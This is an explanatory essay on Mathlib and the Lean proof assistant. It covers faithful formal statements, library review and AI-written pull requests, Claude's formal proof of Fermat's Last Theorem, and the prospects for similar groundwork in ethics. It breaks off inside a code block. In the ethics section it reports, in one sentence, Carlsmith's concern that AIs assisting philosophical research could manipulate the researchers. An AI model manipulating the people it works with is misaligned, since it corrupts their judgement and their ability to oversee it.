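# Mathlib as groundwork for AI-assisted mathematics, and what could do the same for ethics

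## Formal libraries and the question they raise for ethics

A formal library is a maintained collection of definitions and theorems, written in a language that a computer can check step by step, which later work can import. The best known is Mathlib, which mathematicians have been building since 2017. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, counts more than 270,000 theorems in it, and AI systems now use them in their own proofs. Ethics has nothing of that size, but philosophers and computer scientists have put some moral theories into machine-checked form, drawn up definitions of moral concepts, diagrammed arguments and labelled debates. It is an open question whether any of this could do for ethics what Mathlib has done for AI-assisted mathematics.

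### One small theorem in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions and proofs so that a computer can check every step. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* describes it as software with a language for defining objects, specifying their properties and proving that the specifications hold. Examples include Lean, which Mathlib is built on, and Isabelle.

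Take the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. Lean has to have a definition of "odd" first, and de Moura writes it like this:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
```

In words, a natural number n is odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. (`Nat` means the natural numbers, `Prop` a proposition, and `∃` "there exists".) Next comes the formal statement, which is the claim itself in the proof assistant's language, as distinct from any proof of it:

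```
theorem square_of_odd_is_odd : odd n → odd (n * n)
```

The arrow means "if … then". On paper the proof is a line of algebra: (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which again has the form "twice something, plus one". The Lean proof takes the same route in four commands:

```
intro ⟨k₁, e₁⟩
simp [e₁, odd]
exists 2 * k₁ * k₁ + 2 * k₁
lia
```

The first command assumes that n is odd and names the resulting number k₁ and equation e₁, which states that n = 2k₁ + 1. The second substitutes 2k₁ + 1 for n in the goal and unfolds the definition of "odd", so the task becomes finding a k for which the square equals 2k + 1. The third supplies 2k₁² + 2k₁ as that k. Then `lia`, an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, proves the remaining equation.

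Commands of this kind, called tactics, are programs that search for proof steps. They can be large and they can have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them. Whatever the tactics do, they must produce a complete proof written out in a much simpler language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects it. De Moura's talk includes a deliberate mistake, a "proof" that 3 is odd with 2 as the number k. Since 2 · 2 + 1 is 5, Lean rejects it. (The right k is 1.)

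The kernel is small because everyone has to trust it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that Lean translates every definition into a minimal language before the check to keep the kernel small. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* documents a teaching system whose entire trusted checker is 234 lines long. Lean's kernel is bigger, but programmers have independently written several others, and a cautious user can run a proof through all of them.

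Every proof also rests on axioms, which are premises assumed without proof. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, an ordinary theorem should show at most three, all standard principles of Lean's logic. If the list includes any other axiom, someone has added a premise, and the proof establishes the theorem only if that premise is true. An unfinished proof also adds an entry to the list, because Lean treats the gap as an axiom.

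### Valid arguments and true premises

A user could add the moral axiom that causing pain is always wrong, add a second axiom that dentists cause pain, and prove that dentists do wrong. The kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would show both premises. The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. But it is a bad argument because the first premise is false, or at least few people would accept it once they saw where it led.

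An invalid argument fails whether or not its premises are true. For example, "Some lies are wrong; Anna told a lie; so Anna did wrong" has a countermodel, an imagined situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In this case, Anna's lie could be one of the harmless ones. Proof assistants are good at exposing this kind of failure, and they work the same way whether the argument is about mathematics or ethics.

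Checking a proof does not establish that its premises are true. Mathematicians rarely dispute the axioms of their everyday work, so a checked proof usually settles the question for them, but moral philosophers dispute premises most of the time. Opponents of a machine-checked moral argument can see exactly which premises they must reject to avoid the conclusion. This is useful, but they still have to decide whether to reject them.

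### Faithful statements

A second gap is between the formal statement and what its author meant. If a user accidentally drops the "+ 1" from the definition above, `odd` will mean even. The theorem remains provable, since (2k)² = 2(2k²), and the kernel will accept a proof of it under the old name. Every step of that proof is correct, but the theorem is now about even numbers. A formal statement or definition is faithful if it means the same as its informal original, and the kernel cannot check for that. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

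Real projects have gone wrong in this way. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. No number satisfied the attempt's definition of "prime", so the finished proof established only that everything is true of the members of an empty set.

Subtler slips are easier to make. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum, and compares three plausible Lean versions. The first is faithful. The second omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false, since an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. The third reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so that for each point y of the set there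 need only be a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y proves this at once. The third version is more dangerous than the second because a prover will get stuck on the false version but will prove the trivial one, which looks like a success.

As AI systems get better at proving theorems, more of the risk comes from formal statements that don't capture the intended meaning. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to check a statement automatically when a trusted formal version already exists. Proving that the two versions imply each other is not enough to show that they mean the same thing. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other in Lean because Mathlib proves both. Under two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs that differed in meaning. The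 paper proposes a stricter test, which requires turning each statement into the other through permitted steps, such as logical rearrangement or rewriting with the library's equations. This test accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, under the best prompt, 330 of 407 equivalent ones. It still accepts a statement that copies a mistake in the trusted version.

Without a trusted version, someone has to compare the formal text with the English. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, prompts the model to match each clause of the English theorem to a part of the formal statement, then look for anything in the formal statement that the English lacks. People also test definitions on known cases, such as checking that a definition of "odd" includes 3 and excludes 4. DeDeo and Duede call this procedure quasi-empirical because passing tests builds confidence but never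 gives certainty.

With moral concepts, people can disagree about the test cases themselves. A definition of "lie" should exclude honest mistakes, but philosophers disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive, so they would disagree about which other cases the definition should include.

DeDeo and Duede also point out that a formal proof of a theorem need not follow a given informal proof of it, which matters to anyone formalizing a philosopher's argument. Their example is a faulty argument that there is no largest prime: multiply all the numbers from 1 to N, add one, and conclude that the result is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. That conclusion is false for N = 5, where the result is 121, or 11 × 11. The theorem is true and Lean can prove it, but the Lean proof doesn't make the faulty argument valid.

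### What a library adds

Proofs written separately are hard to combine. One author may define an odd number as 2k + 1, another as a number that 2 does not divide, and neither can use the other's theorems until somebody proves that the definitions agree. A library's maintainers choose a common definition and prove the connection once. For example, *feat(data/nat/parity,data/int/parity): odd numbers* added "odd" to mathlib so that people could state olympiad problems more literally. It also added small theorems that translate "odd" into "not even", the form the library already used, so anyone who wrote "odd" could use the existing results.

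Importing also saves a great deal of labour. DeDeo and Duede compare two versions of a proof in additive combinatorics, the study of sums of sets of numbers. The informal paper has seventeen labelled results, such as theorems and lemmas, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Nobody has to write the supporting material again if a library already holds it.

Mistakes in a library also spread to the work built on it. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that if a theorem's hypothesis is silently weakened, later proofs that should not exist can use the theorem as a lemma. Definitions need particular care, because an expert review that Li and colleagues cite found an AI agent's formalization weakest in its choice of definitions, not its proofs.

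### The question for ethics

People who build AI systems have to decide what those systems should value and how they should apply concepts such as honesty in unforeseen situations. Some think that most of the underlying philosophy can wait for better AI help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes the boldest form of this view, which is that the other problems won't matter if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, and that it can solve them if it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept only part of this argument. Joe Carlsmith, who works on the values of the AI model Claude at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, holds a qualified version in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He thinks that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness, moral status and metaethics right,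 but that nobody has to answer them now. Questions about manipulation are an exception, because the AIs that help with later research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

Others want groundwork, meaning shared material prepared now so that later researchers, human or AI, can work faster or more reliably. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who belong to both camps, argue in their Forethought paper that gathering good data and framing well-scoped questions could make useful AI help available sooner, and that even a few months might matter. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the probability at about 60% that AIs could in principle settle major moral questions correctly, and calls for tests of philosophical skill to speed the work. Carlsmith proposes collecting first-rate examples of philosophical reasoning, especially from people facing live decisions. The practical question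 is which preparations would be worth the effort. Mathlib is an imperfect precedent for one kind, because ethics, as Carlsmith points out, never receives the empirical feedback that forecasts eventually do, and may have no objectively correct method.

Several things might serve as groundwork for ethics. The closest to Mathlib would be a set of moral theories formalized in a proof assistant, with their premises stated explicitly. Some results about utility and population ethics are already mathematical enough to build on Mathlib. A formal ontology, a machine-readable list of the kinds of things in a domain with their definitions and relations, could fix shared meanings for words like "duty" and "harm". Argument maps record disagreement in diagrams that show which claims support or attack others. In an annotated corpus, people label the premises, conclusions and moral appeals in real texts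 or debates, giving researchers material to study and AI systems examples to learn from. A scoring procedure sets fixed steps for rating the options in a moral choice, so that different people or machines can compare their ratings.

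## Mathlib: how a shared library of mathematics was built

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when Lean's developers moved much of the language's built-in library into a separate project. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, then at Carnegie Mellon University, led it at first, according to *The Lean Mathematical Library* (2020). The paper was published under the collective name "The mathlib Community", which stood for the 73 people who had contributed by then. New users came for the documentation, a busy online chat room and the library's use of classical logic. Classical logic is the ordinary logic of mathematicians, in which every statement is either true or false even if nobody has a method for finding out which. Many of the new users were pure mathematicians, which was unusual for a proof assistant, and they wanted to formalize current research.

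### Growth from 2017 to 2026

Mathlib's measured size depends on whether blank lines and comments are counted. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that Mathlib had reached two million lines on 28 October 2025. Another user then left out blank lines and comments and got about 1.25 million. The early figures also leave them out, so the smaller number is the comparable one, and it is about nine times the size of the library in December 2019. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) used the count that includes them.

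The latest figures for theorems and people come from *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), a talk from August 2026. Its total of 285,000 theorems includes many that Lean generated automatically. Contributors write the material, reviewers recommend it for acceptance, and maintainers make the final decision. The number of maintainers has hardly changed since January 2025, when Rothgang (2025) counted 28 in *Scaling mathlib*.

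| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | 15,000 lines of code | The mathlib Community |
| December 2019 | 140,000 lines of code, 73 contributors, 11 maintainers | The mathlib Community |
| January 2025 | 28 maintainers | Rothgang |
| August 2025 | 1.9 million lines, including blanks and comments | Baanen and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 2 million lines, or about 1.25 million without blanks and comments | van Doorn and replies |
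| August 2026 | 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions, 770 contributors, 60 reviewers (28 of them maintainers) | Rothgang |

### One lemma for every group

Mathlib is a single library for all fields of mathematics because, according to Rothgang, any part may turn out to be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to be compatible. For example, a number theorist who needs a theorem from analysis can only use it if both fields use the same definition of the real numbers.

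Much of the compatibility comes from a hierarchy of structures, one of which is the group. A group is a set with an operation, written here as multiplication, that obeys three rules. The bracketing of a product makes no difference; there is an element 1 that leaves everything it multiplies unchanged; and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹, so that a⁻¹ · a = 1. The nonzero fractions form a group under ordinary multiplication. The shuffles of a pack of cards also form a group, where multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other.

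In any group, one can cancel a common factor on the left. In Lean the claim looks like this:

```
theorem cancel {G : Type} [Group G] (a b c : G) :
    a * b = a * c → b = c
```

To prove it, multiply both sides of a · b = a · c on the left by a⁻¹. Moving the brackets gives (a⁻¹ · a) · b = (a⁻¹ · a) · c, which is 1 · b = 1 · c, and so b = c. The proof uses only the three rules, so it holds for fractions, shuffles and every other group.

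The part in square brackets makes Lean look for a record that G is a group. Somebody has to create that record for shuffles by supplying the operation and proving the three rules. Lean then finds it automatically, and anyone who works with shuffles can use cancellation.

Records also link one structure to another. A ring has an addition and a multiplication, and its elements always form a group under addition. The integers, the polynomials and the square matrices of a given size are all rings. Mathlib records the link from rings to groups once, and keeps an additive version of theorems such as the one above. When someone registers the polynomials as a ring, Lean can follow the link and apply the additive theorem, that a + b = a + c implies b = c, to polynomials with no further proof. The same is true of the integers and matrices. In December 2019 the hierarchy had 201 structures of this sort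 and 266 links between them.

The natural numbers under addition are not a group, because 3 has no inverse, but cancellation still works. Mathlib therefore has a weaker structure that requires cancellation but not inverses, and a theorem that needs only cancellation can be proved at that level. *Mathlib's values*, the Lean Community's statement of the project's aims, calls for keeping the assumptions of a theorem as weak as possible. Weaker assumptions make the theorem apply more widely. They also save work for people who could have proved the stronger assumption, because they no longer have to do so each time they use the theorem.

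### General definitions and their price

The maintainers prefer more general definitions than textbooks use. A calculus textbook usually assumes real or complex numbers, while Mathlib's calculus also covers the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use and which have a different notion of distance. Mathlib's manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions.

Mathlib's treatment of vector spaces has become more general. A module is like a vector space, except that its scalars may come from any ring, including rings such as the integers, where division is not always possible. In 2019 the library had a separate definition of a vector space, built on that of a module, so every theorem about modules also applied to vector spaces. By August 2026 the separate definition was gone, and users now write "V is a vector space over K" as `Module K V`.

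This makes the library harder for newcomers to use, who will look for "vector space" or "algebraic variety" and find no definition of either. The community has written a phrasebook, and some search tools accept ordinary English.

Some conventions are also surprising. Lean requires a function to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 = 0 and assigns the integral 0 to functions that have no integral. Mathematicians call these junk values. They don't introduce contradictions, because a theorem such as a/a = 1 still requires a to be nonzero, and they often let contributors drop an assumption. But they can mislead anyone checking whether a formal statement is faithful to the original. In the natural numbers, for example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without an error message.

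Experts in the relevant field and experts in Lean therefore both examine new definitions. Most of their choices are about convenience. A vector space is exactly a module over a field, so the two can share a definition without losing any theorems. Moral concepts would be harder to merge, because defining "harm" as one general notion, with physical injury and broken promises as special cases, would mean taking a side in a philosophical dispute.

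### The life of a contribution

A new lemma reaches Mathlib through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the official version of the code. According to Lean Community's guide, *How to contribute to mathlib*, contributors first consider whether the material belongs in the library. It should normally be something that mathematics departments teach or study, and some maintainers should be interested in it, because otherwise nobody will be able to look after it. Contributors then copy the library, add the lemma and open the pull request. The guide recommends small pull requests because they are easier to review.

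A server rebuilds the library with the change to see whether everything still compiles. Programs called linters look for known problems. Baanen and colleagues count 26 linters in Mathlib that inspect the code as its author writes it, with more from the packages Mathlib depends on. Some enforce style rules, such as line length and spacing, so that reviewers don't have to argue about them. Others look for material in the wrong place, such as a file that depends on an unrelated area of mathematics.

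A few linters improve the mathematics. One warns about assumptions that a proof never uses, which the author can often delete to get a more general theorem. A prototype linter addresses the subtraction problem above by flagging subtraction of natural numbers unless the author has made an assumption that rules the problem out.

Human reviewers then read the contribution. The kernel has already checked the proof, so they concentrate on whether the lemma is general enough, has the right name, sits in the right file and fits the material around it. The same mathematics often allows several designs, and some are much easier to use than others. Reviewers also catch malicious code and teach newcomers how the library works.

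Anyone may comment on a pull request. If changes are necessary, it goes back to its author and later returns to the queue. A member of the reviewers' group can then recommend it to the maintainers, much as a referee advises a journal editor, and a maintainer decides. Rothgang examined 4,986 merged pull requests for the 2025 talk and found that 1,659 had such a recommendation first. Finally, a program named bors rebuilds the library and merges the change only if the build succeeds.

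When the maintainers accept the code, they also promise to keep it working indefinitely, so they ask for more than a correct proof. In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and the project's slogan is that "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point".

Names can change after the merge. One pull request from 2026 proposed renaming a theorem about infinite numbers from `ord_nat` to `ord_natCast`. If the old name disappeared, every proof that used it would stop compiling. Mathlib's deprecation system avoids this by keeping the old name for several months as a pointer to the new one, with a warning that gives the replacement. Moving a file is more difficult, because Lean looks for imported files before it can display such a warning. Contributors therefore leave a file under the old name that imports the right files.

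### Why one change can break many proofs

Renaming is easier to handle than a change of definition. Suppose the maintainers changed the definition of "odd" from "equal to 2k + 1 for some k" to "not divisible by 2". The theorem that odd numbers have odd squares would still be true, but its proof would fail because one of its commands supplies a value for k, and the new definition has no k. Every other proof that relied on the old form would also need repair, unless it used a lemma connecting the two definitions.

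Proofs can also break when nobody has changed a definition. Many of them use `simp`, a tactic that simplifies the current goal with whatever rules the library provides. If a contributor adds a new rule, `simp` may simplify the goal further than before, and the next command, written for the old result, fails. One of Mathlib's linters flags commands that expect an exact form but follow a tactic whose output may vary.

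Redesigns can be worth the disruption. Mathlib used to have a combined structure for sets with both an addition and a compatible order, and it needed another combined structure for each stronger version of either part. These combinations multiplied, and Lean spent time searching through them. Yuyang Zhao split them into separate requirements for the addition, the order and their compatibility. Lean's searches for structures took 20% less time, and the whole library compiled 6% faster. However, authors now have to write out several requirements where one used to be enough.

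The change that has taken the most work so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are in effect different languages. Carneiro wrote a program that translated what it could, and the community did the rest by hand. Moving about a million lines took ten months, at roughly a dozen files a day. Where a faithful translation was impossible, they added a note describing the problem. The new library had well over 5,000 of these notes in the summer of 2023, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

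Small changes also take time. On 13 May 2026, Lean Community's *The mathlib review queue*, a public list of pull requests awaiting review, included one that only shortened how a relation was written. It changed 25 files and had been in review for 80 days. Projects outside Mathlib also have to adapt to such changes. Baanen and colleagues warn that if keeping up becomes too much work, a project may never contribute its results back to Mathlib.

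### What large projects took from the library and gave back

The best-known human project built on Mathlib is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. It began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Scholze thought the theorem was fundamental to their new subject, condensed mathematics, which is a way of doing algebra with objects that also have a notion of closeness, such as the real numbers. He wanted more certainty than his own reading of the proof had given him. Johan Commelin led the team, which finished in July 2022.

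Commelin had already spent months with Kevin Buzzard and Patrick Massot defining perfectoid spaces, which were part of the reason Scholze received a Fields Medal. The definition alone took thousands of lines of Lean. For the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the team also had to prove a hard theorem that combined algebra, analysis and topology. Because Mathlib was a single library, they could start from definitions in all three fields that already worked together. They put results of general use that they intended for Mathlib in a separate folder.

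An earlier case shows more exactly how one project can help the next. The cap set problem asks how many points a certain kind of finite grid can hold with no three of them in a line. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt found a solution in 2016, and when Sander Dahmen, Hölzl and Robert Lewis formalized it in 2019, they added a good deal of linear algebra to Mathlib. That same year Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, which concerns functions whose inputs and outputs are true or false. Members of the Lean community formalized his proof within days, in fewer than 450 lines, partly because they could reuse the linear algebra from the cap set project.

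Shared definitions and automatic checking also let many people divide up a proof. The Carleson project formalized a generalization of a difficult theorem about when the sum of a Fourier series converges to the original function. The organizers wrote a detailed informal proof, which they called a blueprint, and 28 contributors turned it into between 35,000 and 40,000 lines of Lean. Many were undergraduates or had no background in analysis. They didn't have to check one another's proofs, because Lean did. Much of the basic harmonic analysis they wrote is suitable for Mathlib, and the pull requests that move it there have their own label.

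Some projects have kept pace with research. In 2023 a team led by Terence Tao took three weeks to formalize the proof of Marton's conjecture, a problem in additive combinatorics, and finished before the authors had submitted their paper. Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took longer. Rothgang listed it as in progress in August 2026, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) listed it as finished that October.

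### Mizar, Isabelle and Rocq

Mathlib joined a field that was already several decades old. Mizar, a proof assistant from the early 1970s, had a library of 3.7 million lines by 2025. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection written for Isabelle, had 4.8 million, although about half of its articles verify or analyse particular algorithms. *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, 2025) listed eight proof systems with libraries of more than a million non-empty lines.

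Several of Mathlib's features came from these predecessors or appeared there first. Review became compulsory for Mizar's library in 2006. Much of Mathlib's structure hierarchy is modeled on Isabelle. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a logic very similar to Lean's. Its Mathematical Components library, which had only about 150,000 lines in 2025, supported the formal proof of the odd order theorem, a landmark in the study of finite groups.

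The Archive of Formal Proofs works more like a journal. Authors submit separate entries, which need not share definitions. Isabelle's logic also does not let a type, meaning a kind of object, depend on a number, which matters for algebra. For instance, one cannot define a type of lists of n real numbers with n left open, and tools written for rings such as the integers do not automatically apply to the integers modulo m. Lean has no such restriction, but Isabelle's automatic proof search was much stronger than Lean's when the mathlib Community compared them.

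Mathematical Components is closer to Mathlib, but it is constructive, meaning that its proofs do not assume that every statement is either true or false. Its users also have to register the integers separately as a ring, a commutative ring and so on. In Mathlib one declaration is enough, and Lean works out the weaker structures by following the links.

The mathlib Community concluded that each of these libraries had some of Mathlib's features but none had them all. Research groups ran most of the other libraries, whereas Mathlib had little central control, and mathematicians and programmers built it together. When mathematicians complained about having to prove something trivial, programmers often wrote a new tactic for it, and the tactic became part of the library.

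### The review queue

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a 2026 comparison of independent proof checkers, reports that the fastest one rechecked the whole library in 63 seconds. Human review takes much longer. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open pull requests in August 2025, and Mathlib's contribution guide listed just under 2,000 in September.

Many of these are waiting for their authors or for another change. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a roadmap that puts the review backlog at about 300 contributions and the median wait at around two weeks, and identifies review as the main limit on the library's growth. Some contributions wait far longer. On 13 May 2026, a definition of directed hypergraphs had been in review for 97 days.

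Mathlib is short of maintainers. It had one for every seven contributors in 2019 and one for every 27 or 28 in August 2026. These ratios exaggerate the burden because not all contributors are still active, but most maintainers also have teaching or other duties. Adding maintainers is slow because they need to know both a field of mathematics and the library's design.

AI makes it much easier to write a pull request. The contribution guide allows AI-written code, but authors have to name the tools they used, explain how they used them, and understand and vouch for every line. It also warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code failed to meet Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". The main problems were generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance. Authors who submit code they don't understand leave the real work to the reviewers.

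One pull request in the May queue illustrates the policy. Its author had defined polygons whose sides do not cross, disclosed that Claude Code had helped with some of the proofs, and edited everything the AI wrote. The pull request was labeled "LLM-generated" and had been in review for 78 days. Those listed next to it had been in review for 18 to 112 days, so this case is not evidence that reviewers avoid AI-assisted work.

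The rules on conversation are stricter. According to Rothgang's August 2026 talk, nobody may use AI to write comments on GitHub or in the community's chat room. People had been answering reviewers' questions with pasted chatbot replies, so reviewers spent their time teaching someone who wasn't learning. Taken literally, the rule also excludes AI-written reviews, but there has been at least one exception. The May queue lists GitHub's automated Copilot reviewer among the commenters on another pull request. The community was still discussing further changes to the policy.

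Xie and colleagues tested how well AI systems can review Mathlib pull requests. They collected nearly 16,000 compiled versions of past pull requests. Mathlib had accepted some of these versions, and contributors had revised or abandoned the rest. An AI system had to judge from the code whether each version was ready to merge. In a smaller test with 500 versions of each kind, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but rejected only 12% of the others. The average of these two figures is 52%, and approving every version would give 50%.

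The test is somewhat unfair to the AI, because an author may abandon a good pull request for lack of time, and no reviewer could tell that from the code. GPT-5.4 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result fits the distinction throughout Mathlib's review process between passing the automatic checks and judging whether the library should contain the code in that form. All of these versions had passed the checks, so only that judgement remained.

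Even competent AI reviewers might not shorten the queue. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation, and it comes from ordinary software, where reviewers also have to look for errors that Lean would catch. The respondents favoured giving reviewers more support and making authors do more of the work before review.

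Another option is to keep most AI-written proofs out of Mathlib's queue. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, quotes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Commelin for a separate library called "merely true". It would automatically accept AI-written proofs from approved accounts if they compile and add no new axioms.

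## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis: what AI took from Mathlib

In 2026, AI systems wrote two Lean proofs, each several times longer than Mathlib. One proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved on paper in the 1990s. The other proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Both import Mathlib, so they are a good test of what a formal library contributes when AI can write millions of lines of proof with little help.

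A library can help an AI system in four ways. The system can learn from the library's proofs during training, import results instead of proving them again, and state new theorems with definitions that experts have already examined. Other people can also check the system's work by installing the same library and software.

### AlphaProof and training on Mathlib

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known early case of a system trained on Mathlib. In 2024 it reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and Lean's website attributes the result to that training.

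AlphaProof used reinforcement learning. It attempted a proof, Lean accepted or rejected the attempt, and training made the steps in accepted proofs more likely. A system that has never seen a Lean proof would almost never write a valid one by chance, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Mathlib's proofs gave AlphaProof a starting point. Most of the practice problems were ordinary mathematics problems that DeepMind translated into Lean with a language model.

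It is harder to say how much training on Mathlib helped the 2026 systems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the Fermat project, describes how the company's AI model, Claude, traced a puzzling error message to an ambiguous name: Mathlib has two different things named Gamma, and Lean could not determine which one the file referred to. A model that had learned Mathlib in training might well know this, but Claude could also have looked it up in the library's files. A clean test would need an equally capable model that had not been trained on Mathlib.

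### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize it since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million. The project promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, which it would assume for the time being.

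Claude proved the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem from Lean's three standard axioms between 7 and 17 August 2026. Dozens of agents, all copies of the model, worked in parallel to write statements, check one another's and prove them. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line goal, though a researcher occasionally suggested what to do next. According to Anthropic, the agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, Buzzard reports that he compiled the code and counted over 13.4 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the model's output would have cost $300,000 at a comparable model's list price, though Anthropic's own costs would be lower.

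The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. It starts by assuming that the equation has a solution, then uses that solution to construct a Frey curve. This is a type of elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions to a certain type of cubic equation. Wiles's argument shows that the Frey curve is modular, meaning that it matches a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then shows that the curve must also match a much simpler kind of modular form. No forms of that kind exist, so the equation has no solution.

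Mathlib had the basic algebra and analysis for this but lacked many of the more advanced objects. In its own assessment of the project, Claude lists modular curves, Hecke algebras and several other parts of modern number theory that it had to build. It also adapted 106 files from two human-written projects outside Mathlib: Buzzard's, and one that had already proved the theorem for exponents called regular primes. According to Buzzard's post, the second project helped because Claude's main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. Every odd prime below 37 is regular, so the second project covers the odd primes below 17.

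The imports therefore saved Claude a lot of elementary work and one awkward special case, but most of the advanced material was new. Claude proved the famous intermediate theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, and the code is not in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept.

### Prove2Me and the failed first attempts

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from these attempts.

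Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). Each theorem's entry contains the Lean statement, the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. A proof may use theorems on the platform that nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that the conclusion follows if those theorems are true, and the platform marks the conclusion as proved once they all have proofs of their own.

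Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Huang showed that if you choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them has √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, if you choose any nine corners of a four-dimensional cube, at least one has two or more neighbours among the other eight.

The proof uses a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for every corner. It has 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbours and 0 everywhere else. Such a matrix has a list of numbers called eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches space in different directions. The proof then needs three lemmas:

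- Half of the eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
- If you delete the rows and columns of the corners you did not choose, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. This follows from Cauchy's interlace theorem, which compares the eigenvalues of a matrix with those of a smaller matrix inside it.
- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

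Together, the lemmas give Huang's result. On Prove2Me, one agent can write the short argument that combines them while others prove the lemmas separately. No agent has to wait for the others or edit the same file.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the platform kept a graph of all the statements and the links between them, so an agent could see what still needed a proof. The ordinary-language descriptions helped agents search for existing results, and separating statements from proofs made compilation faster.

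Dividing up the work helps only if the statements are true. In the sensitivity project, an agent relied on a theorem for part of its argument, and another agent then disproved that theorem. It lacked a condition for a boundary case, which the first agent added. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another reviewer found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

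The successful run used a new harness, the software that runs the agents, gives them tools and coordinates them, as well as the platform. Anthropic introduced the two together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab that helped to build the platform, sees the result as evidence that the environment in which agents work matters as much as the model. The Next Web goes further and calls the platform "the only variable" between failure and success, which is wrong because the harness changed too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own smaller projects, where stronger models and the new system arrived at the same time. They suggest keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness.

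The Prove2Me platform checked each proof separately, assuming that the theorems it used were correct. After it marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything and assembled it into a single Lean project. They also used Claude's version of the theorem to derive the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that was already in Mathlib. This ruled out the possibility that a narrow or unusual definition somewhere in the 13 million lines had weakened the conclusion.

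### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) gives readers of AI-written code four questions for judging a claim that Lean has checked a proof: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel? Such bugs are rare, but Lean's developers had published an account of one a few months earlier.

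Buzzard illustrates the question about statements with a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
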